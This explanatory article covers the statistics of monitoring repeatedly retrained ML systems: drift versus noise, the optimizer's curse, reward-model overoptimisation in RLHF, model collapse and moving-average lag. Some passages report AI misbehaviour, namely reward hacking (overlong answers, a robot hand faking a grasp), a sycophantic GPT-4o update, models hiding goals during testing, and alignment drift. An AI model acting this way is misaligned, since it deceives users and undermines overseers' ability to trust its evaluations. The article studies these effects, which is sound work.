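# Why averaging misses systematic drift in repeatedly optimised systems

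## Random error, systematic error and drift

In the monitoring of machine-learning systems, drift is an error that grows in one direction over time or over successive versions of a system. Random error is the scatter that every measurement shows around its proper value. Teams judge their systems largely by averages, such as the share of test questions a model answers correctly or the mean of last month's scores. Averaging reduces scatter but not an error that has the same sign every time. When a team retrains and re-releases a system many times a year, such errors can accumulate in steps too small to notice individually.

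### The parts of a measured score

The distinction is much older than machine learning. The JCGM, the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology, which maintains the international vocabulary of measurement, defines random error as the component that "in replicate measurements varies in an unpredictable manner". Its average over endless repetitions is generally taken to be zero. Systematic error is the rest: in the JCGM definition, the component that "remains constant or varies in a predictable manner". An error that grows by the same amount every month is therefore systematic, although it is not constant. Statisticians call the systematic part bias, meaning the gap between what a procedure gives on average and the true value. (The JCGM keeps "measurement bias" for an estimate of that gap, and neither use has anything to do with prejudice.)

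A monitored score then has three parts:

yₜ = m + bₜ + eₜ

Here yₜ is the score of release t, where a release is a retrained or modified version that a team puts into use. The true level at the start is m. The systematic part, bₜ, is zero at the start and may change later. The noise, eₜ, has an average of zero and a standard deviation, or typical size, of σ.

Whether bₜ counts as an error depends on the question being asked. If accuracy has truly fallen from 90% to 88%, a score of 88% correctly measures today's release. It is a two-point error only if we assume that the system still works as it did at launch, which is the assumption monitoring is meant to check. A test that had become two points harder would produce the same bₜ even if the system had not changed.

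*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a guide to the statistics of language-model tests, similarly splits the score on a single question into a mean and a random part that averages zero. The error bars that follow from this split describe only the random part, so they contain no information about bₜ.

### Why averaging removes noise and keeps bias

Take n measurements whose noise terms are independent, each with variance σ² (the variance is the average squared deviation, the square of the standard deviation). Add the noise terms and square the sum. The result contains n squares, each worth σ² on average, and a large number of cross-products of one noise term with another. Two independent terms agree in sign as often as they disagree, in the sense that their product averages zero, so the cross-products drop out. The sum has variance nσ² and standard deviation σ√n. To get the mean, divide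 by n:

standard error of the mean = σ√n / n = σ/√n

The noise in the total grows more slowly than the number of measurements, n, so dividing by n leaves less noise in the average as n increases. Taking four times as many measurements halves the random error.

If every measurement also has the same offset b, the offsets add up to nb, and dividing by n gives b. The mean is then m + b plus noise that shrinks as n grows, so no number of measurements will average out the offset.

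Mean squared error combines the two parts. The error of the mean is b plus the averaged noise; its square is b², plus twice their product, plus the squared noise. The product averages zero, which leaves

mean squared error = bias² + variance = b² + σ²/n

Suppose that b is −1 point and σ is 1 point. A single score has a mean squared error of 1 + 1 = 2, or a typical error of 1.41 points. The mean of 100 scores has a mean squared error of 1 + 0.01 = 1.01, or a typical error of just over 1 point. The 99 extra tests remove less than a third of the typical error, and further testing can remove almost none of the rest. The extra tests do give a very precise estimate of m + b. Someone who knows m from another source can subtract it to find the offset, but anyone else is left with a precise, wrong estimate of m. The JCGM likewise notes that a systematic error can be corrected only if it is known.

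### A model that loses a tenth of a point per release

The example used throughout is a model that initially answers 90% of questions correctly. A team retrains it every week and scores each release on 900 new questions. True accuracy falls by 0.1 percentage point with each release, but the team doesn't know this.

For questions marked right or wrong, the variance of a single mark is p(1 − p), where p is the true accuracy. At 90% this gives 0.09, a standard deviation of 0.3. The square root of 900 is 30, so the standard error of one release's score is 0.3/30 = 0.01, or 1 point. (At 80% accuracy it would be 1.3 points; the example keeps it at 1 for simplicity.)

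A single week's loss is thus a tenth of the noise. Comparing two consecutive releases adds more noise, because both scores have random error. Miller's formula for independent scores gives a standard error of √(1² + 1²), or about 1.4 points, for the difference. If the noise is normally distributed, the newer release scores higher about 47% of the time, even though it is worse. The team would need 90,000 questions per release to reduce the standard error of one score to 0.1 point.

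The same difficulty affects real comparisons with larger differences. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for analysing such tests, notes that when a model is scored twice, its two scores can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. Its re-analysis of one public comparison found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

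The figure of 1 point also assumes that errors on different questions are independent. Test questions often come in groups, such as several questions about one passage, and a model that misreads the passage will miss several of them together. The cross-products then no longer average zero. Miller measured this effect on real scores from Anthropic's models. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the correct standard error was about three times the naive one, which assumes independence. On RACE-H, another reading test, it was only 10% larger than the naive one. A team that ignores such grouping may greatly overestimate how much independent data it has.

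If the team scored every release on the same 900 questions, an unusually easy selection would raise all the scores alike. The error from selecting the questions, which is random for a single test, would become systematic across releases. The JCGM wording "in replicate measurements" matters here because whether an error is random depends on what one repeats.

### Three rates of growth

A random walk is a third pattern, between pure noise and drift. The level moves by an independent random step each period, and the steps accumulate. After n steps of typical size s, the level is typically s√n from its start, which is the calculation above without the final division. The Santa Fe Institute's online course *Random Walks* gives a worked answer of 3.16 for ten steps of length one.

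Each retraining could move true accuracy up or down at random, in steps with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, instead of lowering it steadily. After n releases, the table compares the error of an average of n scores when true accuracy is constant, the typical distance covered by the random walk, and the loss from steady drift, all in percentage points.

| Releases (n) | Average of pure noise, 1/√n | Random walk, 0.5√n | Drift, 0.1n |
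|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 1.58 | 1.0 |
| 25 | 0.20 | 2.50 | 2.5 |
| 50 | 0.14 | 3.54 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 5.00 | 10.0 |

Drift is at first by far the smallest of the three. It equals the noise in a single score after ten releases and the random walk after 25, about half a year of weekly releases. The number of releases drift needs to match the random walk is the square of the ratio of the walk's step to the drift per release, here (0.5/0.1)² = 25, so halving the drift would raise it to 100.

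After 25 releases, drift has lowered accuracy by 2.5 points, which equals the random walk's typical distance. If the steps are normally distributed, a walk with no preferred direction will have lost at least that much in about one case in six. So even a team that knew true accuracy exactly at the start and at release 25 could not infer drift from a loss of that size. After 100 releases, drift has lowered accuracy by 10 points, twice the walk's typical distance, and a walk would lose that much in only about one case in 44. The loss from drift has quadrupled since release 25, but its ratio to the walk's typical distance has only doubled, so evidence of drift builds up more slowly than the damage.

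Definitions of drift vary. Electropedia's *drift* (2001), an electrotechnical dictionary entry, describes a generally slow and continuous change in an instrument's reading that is "not necessarily in the same direction", which would include a random walk. The narrower sense, in which the change has a single direction, distinguishes the last two columns of the table.

### Steps, trends and trends that level off

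Systematic change also comes in different shapes. In a sudden step, bₜ drops once and stays there. In a steady trend, it falls by the same amount every time, as in the running example. In a trend that levels off, the losses get smaller until the system settles at a new level. For example, if a system were eventually to lose 2 points, with each release bringing 5% of the loss still to come, it would lose 0.1 point at the first release and be down 0.8 point after ten, against 1.0 for the steady trend. With a standard error of 1 point, nobody could tell the two trends apart at that stage. After 100 releases, the loss would be 2 points for the trend that levels off and 10 points for the steady one.

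Research on concept drift sorts changes in a similar way. Concept drift is a change over time in the relation between inputs and correct outputs, though the term is also used more loosely for any change in the data. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) defines a drift by its start and end points. The distance between them is the drift's width, which is zero for an abrupt drift and positive for two slower forms, incremental and gradual drift. In an incremental drift, a single pattern changes continuously. In a gradual drift, an old and a new pattern coexist for a while, and the new one accounts for a growing share of cases. The definition suits a step or a trend that levels off, but it fits a steady trend less easily because a steady trend has no end point while it continues.

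An average score may not distinguish incremental from gradual drift, because a slow worsening on all cases and a rising share of hard cases can produce the same curve. Incremental drift matches the running example more closely. It is also harder to detect midway, because its intermediate stages may not be statistically significant, as *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) notes. The benchmarking framework leaves out incremental drift and concentrates on abrupt and gradual drift. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) does not count isolated outliers and noise as concept drift.

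### Alarms and delays

A monitoring rule takes observations one at a time until it raises an alarm. Halme and Koivunen trace such rules to industrial quality control in the 1920s and 1930s in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026). An alarm before any change has begun is a false alarm. The average run length is the mean number of observations before an alarm. For a process that never changes, it is called the average run length to false alarm, and a good rule keeps it high.

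*Two Types of Errors When Using SPC* (statistical process control) analyses the simplest rule, which is to raise an alarm whenever an observation lies more than three standard deviations from its expected value. If the noise is normally distributed, each observation has a 0.0027 chance of triggering a false alarm, so the average run length is 1/0.0027, or about 370 observations. In the running example, the limits would be 87% and 93%, and with weekly releases, a false alarm would occur about once every seven years.

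The same calculation applies after a real change, provided the new chance of an alarm stays the same from one release to the next. For a sudden, permanent loss of 1 point, that chance is about 0.023, so the average run length is 44 releases. Under a steady trend, the chance rises with each release, and we have to add up the probabilities release by release instead.

Detection delay is the number of observations between the start of a change and the alarm. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, argues for measuring it as the expected delay for each possible starting time, given that no false alarm came first, rather than as an average run length that assumes the change happens at the beginning. The starting time matters for rules that carry over evidence from earlier observations. Halme and Koivunen simulated four such rules and found that the delay was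 longest for a change at the outset, when the accumulated evidence is furthest from the alarm threshold.

Reducing false alarms means taking longer to detect a real change. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a simulated series whose mean rises by a tenth of a standard deviation after observation 500, a change invisible to the eye. With the alarm threshold at 2, the detection rule needed 60 observations to detect the change. A threshold of 1 would have detected it sooner, but it produced a false alarm at observation 112, nearly 400 observations before the change. These numbers come from one simulated series and would differ in another.

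Delayed detection does more harm under drift than after a step. A step does the same harm at every release until someone notices it, whereas the harm from drift grows with each release. The accumulated shortfall under drift therefore rises roughly with the square of the delay. In the running example, it totals about 47 points over the first 30 releases and 183 over the first 60.

### A changing world and a changing system

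Accuracy depends on a model and on the cases that it meets, and either can change. Let A(model, world) stand for true accuracy. The total change since launch is then the sum of two differences:

[A(new model, new world) − A(old model, new world)] + [A(old model, new world) − A(old model, old world)]

The second category is drift that occurs when the world changes but the model stays the same. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* gives the examples of consumers changing their habits in a pandemic, a regulator writing new rules and equipment failing. Sometimes only the mix of inputs changes, which is called virtual drift. In real drift, the correct answer for a given input changes, and detecting this typically requires new, correctly labelled cases.

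The first bracket is the effect of the team's own changes, measured on current cases. Standard definitions of concept drift do not cover this effect because they define drift as a change in the data, and retraining can make a model worse even when the data has not changed. The running example shows this effect alone, since its second bracket is zero. In practice the two effects often occur together, because teams often retrain in response to changes in the data, and the gain from adapting to those changes can hide a loss from the retraining itself. A team that has kept an old release can estimate the brackets separately by scoring that release on new cases.

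Another possibility is JCGM's *instrumental drift*, a change in a reading caused by the instrument rather than the quantity measured. NIST's *Drift*, a page in its engineering handbook, gives heat build-up during measurement as a frequent cause. The counterpart in machine learning would be an automatic grader that became more lenient after an update, which would raise the score of an archived release along with all the others.

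Of these causes, only the team's own changes repeat with every release. If each retraining were as likely to help as to harm, the effects would add up to a random walk. For a loss to grow in proportion to the number of releases, something must push successive changes in the same direction, and selecting each version by an imperfect score can do that.

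## How repeated selection gives errors a direction

Before each release, a team typically trains several candidate versions and releases the one with the best score. The score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the quality the team wants. Even if the errors in the scores are purely random, a candidate with a lucky score is more likely to be chosen than an equally good one with an unlucky score.

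### The winner's luck

If ten candidates have exactly equal quality and the noise in their scores is independent and normal with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the average of the ten scores is unbiased. The highest score, however, is on average 1.54σ above the true quality, because that is the expected maximum of ten such draws. In the running example, testing on 900 questions gives a noise of 1 point. A team that tested each candidate on a separate set of 900 questions and reported the highest score would therefore report about 91.5% for a model whose true accuracy is 90%.

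*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect. The overstatement grows slowly with the number of candidates, from 0.56σ for two equal candidates to 0.85σ for three, 2.04σ for 30 and 2.51σ for 100. Real differences between candidates reduce it, because the choice then depends less on luck. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives figures for three candidates at equal intervals of quality. With intervals of 1σ, the best candidate wins 73% of the time and the winner's score is still 0.54σ too high on average. (The original paper gave 0.22σ because of a simulation error.) With intervals of 3σ, the overstatement almost vanishes.

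Averaging over many such choices does not remove the error. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post by a statistician who had worked on the problem independently, describes someone who picks the better-looking of two options in each of many situations, then averages the estimates for the options picked. If the two options are always equally good, the average is 0.56σ too high, however many situations it covers. The statistician points out that the choices themselves may be sensible even though the estimate of their value is wrong.

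The overstatement is not yet drift. If the ten candidates are equal, the released model is as good as its predecessor, and a test on new questions will on average show 90% again. But a team that compared each winner's score with a fresh score for the current release would record a gain of 1.5 points every week. After ten releases it would have counted 15 points of progress in a system that had not changed. (With one test set reused for every choice, even the follow-up test would repeat the winner's luck.)

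### A quality nobody selects for

Selection can also change qualities that play no part in the choice. Let S be a candidate's proxy score, measured in standard deviations from the average candidate. Let Q be some other quality, with standard deviation s among the candidates and correlation r with the proxy. If the relation between them is a straight line, then

Q = average + r × s × S + remainder

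where the remainder averages zero at every value of S. The winner's S is on average i, the selection intensity, which is 1.54 for the best of ten. The remainder still averages zero for the winner, so

expected change in Q per round = r × s × i

Animal breeders use the same calculation to predict how breeding for one trait will alter another.

Suppose the team in the running example trains ten candidates a week and releases the one that trial users rate highest. Accuracy hardly differs between candidates, with a spread of 0.1 point, and its correlation with the ratings is −0.65, perhaps because users like confident answers whether or not they are right. (OpenAI withdrew an update of GPT-4o in 2025 because it flattered users.) The expected change in accuracy is −0.65 × 0.1 × 1.54 = −0.1 point per release, the loss assumed in the example. Each week's candidates start from the previous winner,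 so the losses add up.

With zero correlation, the winner's accuracy still differs slightly from the average candidate's, but it is equally likely to be higher or lower, so accuracy changes only by a random walk with steps of 0.1 point. The table compares the two parts of the change, in percentage points, for several correlations, keeping the same spread and still selecting the best of ten candidates.

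| Correlation with proxy | Expected change after 100 releases | Typical random part after 100 releases | Releases before drift exceeds the random part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | never |
| −0.1 | −1.5 | 1.00 | 42 |
| −0.3 | −4.6 | 0.97 | 5 |
| −0.65 | −10.0 | 0.85 | 1 |

With a correlation of −0.1, the proxy accounts for only 1% of the variance in accuracy among candidates, yet the resulting drift exceeds the random walk within a year of weekly releases. The last column does not depend on the spread, because a larger spread increases the drift and the random walk by the same factor.

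More testing reduces noise in the ratings but can speed up the loss, because noise weakens the ratings' correlation with everything else. If half of the variance in the ratings is noise, a measured correlation of −0.65 would be −0.92 without it. A team that recruited enough trial users to remove the noise would choose more accurately by the wrong standard, and the expected loss would rise from 0.10 to 0.14 point per release.

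The formula gives the change in one round. Extending it to a hundred rounds assumes that r and s stay the same, which they may not. The trend would level off if candidates became more alike, or if users started to notice the mistakes and mark them down. But the relation between proxy and quality can also get worse as selection continues.

### When the proxy gives way

Goodhart's law is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measures how this happens in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first train a reward model to predict which of two answers people will prefer, and use it as a proxy for those preferences. They then train a language model to produce answers with a high predicted reward.

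Human judgements were too expensive for the number of measurements needed, so Gao and colleagues used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised GPT-3 models against each proxy and recorded the gold score as optimisation progressed. They used both best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, and reinforcement learning (RL), which changes the model itself.

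Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original model's. For best-of-n it is log n − (n − 1)/n, so the best of ten is 1.4 units away and the best of 60,000 is 10 units away. With d for the square root of the divergence, the gold scores followed

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

RL: R = d(α − β log d)

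The constants α and β depend on the proxy. The gold score peaks where its slope is zero, at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and log d = α/β − 1 for RL. Beyond that point, the gold score falls while the proxy score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n form from data up to n = 1,000, then confirmed its predictions up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data reduced the damage. The size of the language model made little difference to where the gold score peaked.

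The winner's luck cannot explain the fall. If the proxy is the true quality plus independent normal noise, the expected gain in quality is a fixed share of the gain in score:

true gain = score gain × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of noise)

Suppose candidates differ in true quality by 0.5 point and the noise is 1 point. The share is then 0.25/1.25, or a fifth. The best of ten scores 1.72 points above average but is really only 0.34 point better. The true gain is smaller than the measured gain, but it is always positive, however hard one selects. Gao and colleagues call this effect regressional Goodhart and associate it with α.

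Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation moves the answers outside the range where the proxy was reliable. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. In other experiments, they had seen optimised models produce very long answers where people wanted short ones. In the previous formula, the correlation between length and quality starts positive and later turns negative, while optimising the proxy keeps making answers longer.

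The experiments date from the GPT-3 era and did not cover models capable of deliberately manipulating the proxy. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same rise and fall in methods that train on preferences directly, without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's judgements as the gold standard. The RL formula fitted these results too, but a quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well. The evidence is therefore better for a turning point than for any particular formula.

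Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much improvement the training data allows. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and varied the number of comparisons M from 600 to 300,000. In their theory, the best achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of either log M or the divergence, whichever is smaller. Squaring the number of comparisons would thus raise the ceiling by about 41%, provided that the divergence is not the limit. The measured peaks fitted this curve closely, although a simple logarithm fitted almost as well for the smallest proxies. Aouad and colleagues compare the process to picking the largest of many normal random numbers using noisy comparisons, which is the same problem as that of the ten candidates. All their answers came from a fixed model, so they did not test the effect of retraining it.

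### Replacing the proxy between rounds

A fixed proxy is the worst case for a system that a team optimises repeatedly. In iterated RLHF, the team collects new human feedback and trains a new reward model before each round. Gao and colleagues worked out what their formula implies for this. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, and α and β stay the same, the total is

k × (d/k) × (α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

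The system gains βd log k compared with a single round over the same distance. New reward models therefore offset part of the extremal loss, but they don't change the α term or the regressional loss it includes. The result assumes that distances add up from round to round, which Gao and colleagues did not test.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran the iterated procedure in AlpacaFarm, a simulated benchmark. Overoptimisation tended to decrease from round to round as the reward models came closer to the true preferences. But with some ways of starting each new round, the system often failed to recover from early overoptimisation. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, adds that the gains from retraining shrink over successive rounds.

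So repeated optimisation doesn't have to make errors grow, at least when each round brings new information about what people want. In the simulations, that information comes from a gold standard that is correct by definition, but human feedback can be consistently wrong. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball without actually grasping it. New judgements made from the same camera angle would contain the same mistake, and a new reward model would learn it again.

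Random mistakes in the feedback matter much less, because they tend to average out over many comparisons. When Aouad and colleagues made the labels noisy, about a third of them changed, but the gains still followed roughly the same curve.

### Errors with heavy tails

Whether the true gain is always positive depends on the shape of the noise. In a normal distribution, large errors are so rare that a very high score usually reflects both quality and luck. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the probability of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential, so a very high score most likely comes from one enormous error.

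*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) considers selection that keeps only candidates whose proxy score is above a threshold, where the score is quality plus an independent error. It proves that if the error has sufficiently heavier tails than quality, the survivors' average quality returns to that of an unselected candidate as the threshold rises, so extreme selection achieves nothing even when mild selection works. It also proves that if the error has light enough tails and quality has no upper limit, the survivors' average quality grows without limit.

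The same problem affects the usual safeguard in RLHF, a penalty on the KL divergence from the original model. With heavy-tailed error, a model can behave almost exactly as before but very rarely produce an answer with an extremely high reward. These rare answers can make its average reward arbitrarily high while the divergence stays close to zero, so the penalty does not prevent them.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and mostly found distributions close to normal. They also searched for answers with extreme rewards. If a model gave the best answer they found in 1% of its responses, the average reward would rise by only about 0.026, while divergence would increase by 13 units, more than from choosing the best of 60,000 answers. Stronger searches might find worse cases, but heavy tails do not seem to explain the decline that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa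 and colleagues suspect instead that error and quality are not independent.

Kwa and colleagues give an example of how much this matters. Suppose quality is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Candidates within 1 of the average have an error with a standard deviation of 2, and all others have no error. The error averages zero at every level of quality, so the proxy is unbiased. To score 10 or more, an excellent candidate needs a quality of 10 standard deviations, whereas a mediocre one needs an error of about 4.5 standard deviations. Practically all the top scorers are therefore mediocre. As the threshold rises, their average quality approaches 1, rather than zero as Kwa and colleagues state, because candidates at the upper edge of the mediocre range need the smallest error to reach it. With either value, extreme selection cannot find the excellent candidates.

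"Catastrophic" here means only that selection ends up no better than making no choice. If the error is independent of quality, selection cannot end up worse than that. Quality can fall below its starting level only if high errors tend to occur with low quality, as in the running example.

### Feeding errors back

A team can also turn noise into a lasting error by adjusting the system in response to every result, even without choosing between candidates. The statistician W. Edwards Deming demonstrated this by dropping marbles through a funnel at a target. The marbles scatter around the point below the funnel with standard deviation σ, and the experimenter follows one of four rules.

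1. Leave the funnel alone. The scatter is σ.
2. After each drop, move the funnel from its present position to compensate for the last miss. The funnel is then always off target by the previous drop's error, with the sign reversed. Each miss combines two independent errors, so the scatter rises to σ√2, about 41% more.
3. Measure the correction from the target rather than from the funnel's present position. The misses swing from one side to the other and grow, typically reaching σ√n after n drops.
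4. Put the funnel over the spot where the last marble landed. The misses form a random walk, which also typically reaches σ√n.

In the running example, suppose true accuracy would otherwise stay at 90%. A team following the second rule would retune the model every week to make up the latest shortfall, which would add a weekly variation of 1 point. Under the fourth rule, the team would tune each release to match the last measured score, and after 100 releases accuracy would typically be 10 points from where it began. Neither rule gives the error a preferred direction, but the fourth makes errors accumulate that would otherwise have averaged out.

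Training a model on the output of its predecessor resembles the fourth rule. In the simplest case, the first model is a normal distribution fitted to 100 data points, and each later model is a normal distribution fitted to 100 points drawn from the previous one. The mean wanders at random, but the variance tends to shrink because the standard maximum-likelihood fit underestimates it by 1% on average. After 100 generations, the expected variance is 37% of the original. Rare cases disappear first. Shumailov and colleagues described such a loss in language models in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024).

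Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that the collapse comes from replacing the old data, and that it does not occur if each generation's output is added to everything before it. The normal distribution shows why. When the data accumulate, the tenth batch makes up only a tenth of the total and moves the mean a tenth as far. The variance of the fitted mean is then at most

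(σ²/100) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) = 1.64 × σ²/100

however many generations follow. The expected variance of the distribution never falls by more than 1.6%.

The disagreement is largely about which case resembles practice. Developers rarely delete their original data, but they don't train on everything either. If the training set stays the same size while the pool fills with model output, each generation sees less of the original data. Accumulation also works much better against random errors than against consistent ones. If every generation's output adds a bias of b, replacing the data gives a total bias of 100b after 100 generations, while accumulating it gives b × (1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/101), or about 4.2b. The total under accumulation is much smaller, but it still grows without limit as generations are added.

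### The Alignment Drift Hypothesis

Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal applied similar reasoning to AI alignment in their 2025 Alignment Drift Hypothesis. A system is aligned, roughly, if it pursues what its developers intend. The hypothesis is that a system that starts out aligned will become less so over many rounds of modification and selection. Developers can measure a system's performance far more easily than its intentions, so selection does not directly protect alignment, just as it does not directly protect accuracy in the running example.

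One objection is that if repeated changes wear away good intentions, they should also wear away covert misalignment, in which a model hides its goals and behaves well under testing, because the hidden goals go through the same rounds of training. This weakens the case that a model would scheme consistently over many versions. It offers less reassurance about alignment, since losing one bad goal does not restore the intended one.

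In a toy population that Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal simulated, alignment fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of selection steps. On such a curve, alignment falls as much between steps 10 and 100 as between steps 1 and 10. If it fell by one unit between steps 1 and 10, it would have fallen by three units by step 1,000. A team that extrapolated the early loss in a straight line would be far too pessimistic, because it would predict a fall of about 100 units. A team that saw the losses slow down might also wrongly conclude that they had stopped.

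The simulation shows that the mechanism can work if its assumptions hold, but it does not show that real models meet those assumptions. Experiments with fine-tuned language models were inconclusive, and Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal think the hypothesis is probably false for current language-model agents.

### Random diffusion or consistent pressure

Alignment researchers also disagree about what would drive such a loss. Some argue that most possible goals are bad, so a system whose goals change more or less at random, as in diffusion, will probably end up with bad ones. Critics answer that random change would affect human values too, and they worry more about training that consistently rewards the wrong behaviour. For example, if a stock-trading system can earn more by manipulating the market, every round of training for profit pushes it towards manipulation.

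In the selection formula, a correlation of zero corresponds to diffusion and any other value to pressure. The formula assumes that a random change is as likely to improve a quality as to harm it, which is not true of a system that starts at its best. Suppose that such a system's behaviour can vary in many ways and that the loss is proportional to the squared distance from the best point. The expected squared distance of a random walk from its starting point grows in proportion to the number of steps, so the expected loss does too. Random changes would then produce a steady decline much like the one in the running example, even without consistent pressure.

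A single declining average therefore cannot distinguish diffusion from consistent pressure. A team could instead retrain several copies of the same release separately, with the same selection score, and compare how their behaviour has changed. Under diffusion, the copies would change in different ways, and the average of their changes would shrink towards zero as the team added more copies. Consistent pressure would push all the copies in the same direction, as happened with the models that learned to write overlong answers, so the average would still show that direction.

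## Averaging over time

Most teams have only one line of releases, and their main evidence about it is a history of noisy scores. They often smooth these scores with a moving average, the mean of the last n scores, recalculated after every release. If true accuracy is constant, the moving average has a random error of σ/√n. If accuracy is falling, most of the scores in the average come from releases that were more accurate than the current one.

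### The lag of a moving average

The newest score in the window is 0 releases old and the oldest is n − 1 releases old, so the average age is (n − 1)/2. With a loss of d per release, the moving average is too high by

lag = d(n − 1)/2

The lag is a bias, and its square adds to the variance:

mean squared error = σ²/n + d²(n − 1)²/4

A longer window reduces the first term and increases the second. The table gives the results for the running example, with σ = 1 and d = 0.1, in percentage points. The typical error includes the lag, which the nominal standard error ignores.

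| Window (releases) | Nominal standard error | Lag | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.10 | 0.59 |
| 6 | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 20 | 0.22 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| 50 | 0.14 | 2.45 | 2.45 |

The best averaging window is six releases. A window of 20 is hardly better than the newest score alone. At release 50, true accuracy is 85%, but the average of all 50 scores will be close to 87.45%. A team that added the usual 95% confidence interval would report about 87.2% to 87.7%, and the true value would be 17 standard errors below the average.

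A moving average delays the decline but does not hide it. Once the window is full, the lag stays the same, so the average falls by 0.1 point per release, just as true accuracy does. An average over the whole history is worse because its window keeps growing. It falls at only half the true rate, and after 100 releases it is 4.95 points too high. (Exponentially weighted averages, which give older scores less and less weight, also lag behind a trend.)

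Setting the derivative of the mean squared error to zero gives the best window:

n²(n − 1) = 2σ²/d²

In the running example, the right-hand side is 200, so n is about 6.2. For slow drift, the best window is roughly proportional to d to the power −2/3. If the drift were eight times slower, the best window would be about four times as long and the typical error about half as large. But a team can use this formula only if it already knows d.

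Han, Huang and Wang (2024), in *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift*, derive the same power of −2/3 and propose a rule for choosing the window without knowing d. For each possible window, the rule compares the average with those over all shorter windows, subtracts an allowance for noise from each gap, and treats whatever is left as bias. It then picks the window with the smallest sum of estimated bias and noise allowance. Han and colleagues prove that the resulting error is within a constant and a logarithmic factor of the best window's error.

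Those factors matter when drift is slow. Suppose the team in the running example applies the rule after 50 releases and wants the guarantee to hold with 90% probability. The average of all 50 scores will be about 1.8 points above the average of the last 14, but the rule allows about 1.85 points for noise. No other comparison with the full record comes closer to revealing the drift, so the rule would usually keep almost the whole record, and the average would be about 2 points too high. *Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting* (2026) takes a similar approach to market data, choosing the longest window without a statistically significant shift. That window could also contain drift too slow to reach significance.

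### The Allan variance

Clock makers faced a similar problem because the frequency of an atomic clock is noisy and also wanders, so averaging it for longer does not always give a better estimate. Riley and Howe (2008) explain in the NIST guide *Handbook of Frequency Stability Analysis* that, for some kinds of clock noise, the ordinary standard deviation keeps growing as the record gets longer. In 1966, David Allan introduced a measure that uses the differences between neighbouring averages instead of their distances from the overall mean.

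To calculate the Allan variance, cut the record into consecutive blocks of n scores and average each block. Then take the difference between each block's average and the next one's, square the differences, average the squares and halve the result:

AVAR(n) = ½ × average of (next block's average − this block's average)²

The factor of one half makes the result easy to compare with the ordinary variance. If the noise is independent, the difference between two block averages has variance 2σ²/n, and half of that is σ²/n, the variance of a single block average.

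The analyst repeats the calculation for several block lengths and plots the results on logarithmic axes. Each kind of change then gives a straight line with its own slope.

| Kind of change | Allan variance | Slope on the plot |
|---|---|---|
| White noise (independent errors of size σ) | σ²/n | −1 |
| Flicker noise | constant | 0 |
| Random walk with steps of size s | about s²n/3 | +1 |
| Linear drift of d per release | d²n²/2 | +2 |

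Flicker noise lies between white noise and a random walk. Its slow fluctuations are stronger than its fast ones by just enough that longer averaging neither helps nor harms. For linear drift, the averages of adjacent blocks differ by nd, so the Allan variance, which is half the square of that difference, is d²n²/2. *On the measurement of frequency and of its sample variance* gives the same result for a clock with a steady frequency drift. Many plots show the square root of the Allan variance, which halves all the slopes.

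In the running example, noise and drift together give 1/n + 0.005n². This is 0.330 for blocks of four, 0.325 for blocks of five and 0.347 for blocks of six, so the minimum is at five. Beyond that, lengthening the blocks increases the drift term by more than it reduces the noise term. *Spectral analysis and Allan variance calculation in the case of phase noise* (2012) likewise uses the plot to find the point after which more data no longer reduce the variance.

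Haeri, Beal and Jerath, in *Near-optimal Moving Average Estimation at Characteristic Timescales*, used this minimum to choose the window for a moving average. In simulations with noisy measurements, they compared its mean squared error with that of the best possible window. The error was 7% higher for a steady ramp, 2.5% higher for a random walk and up to 33% higher for a sine wave. Haeri and colleagues remark that windows chosen this way tend to be too long, but for a steady trend the formulas give a window that is too short, with five releases instead of six in the running example. The difference in mean squared error is small, at 0.240 compared with 0.229.

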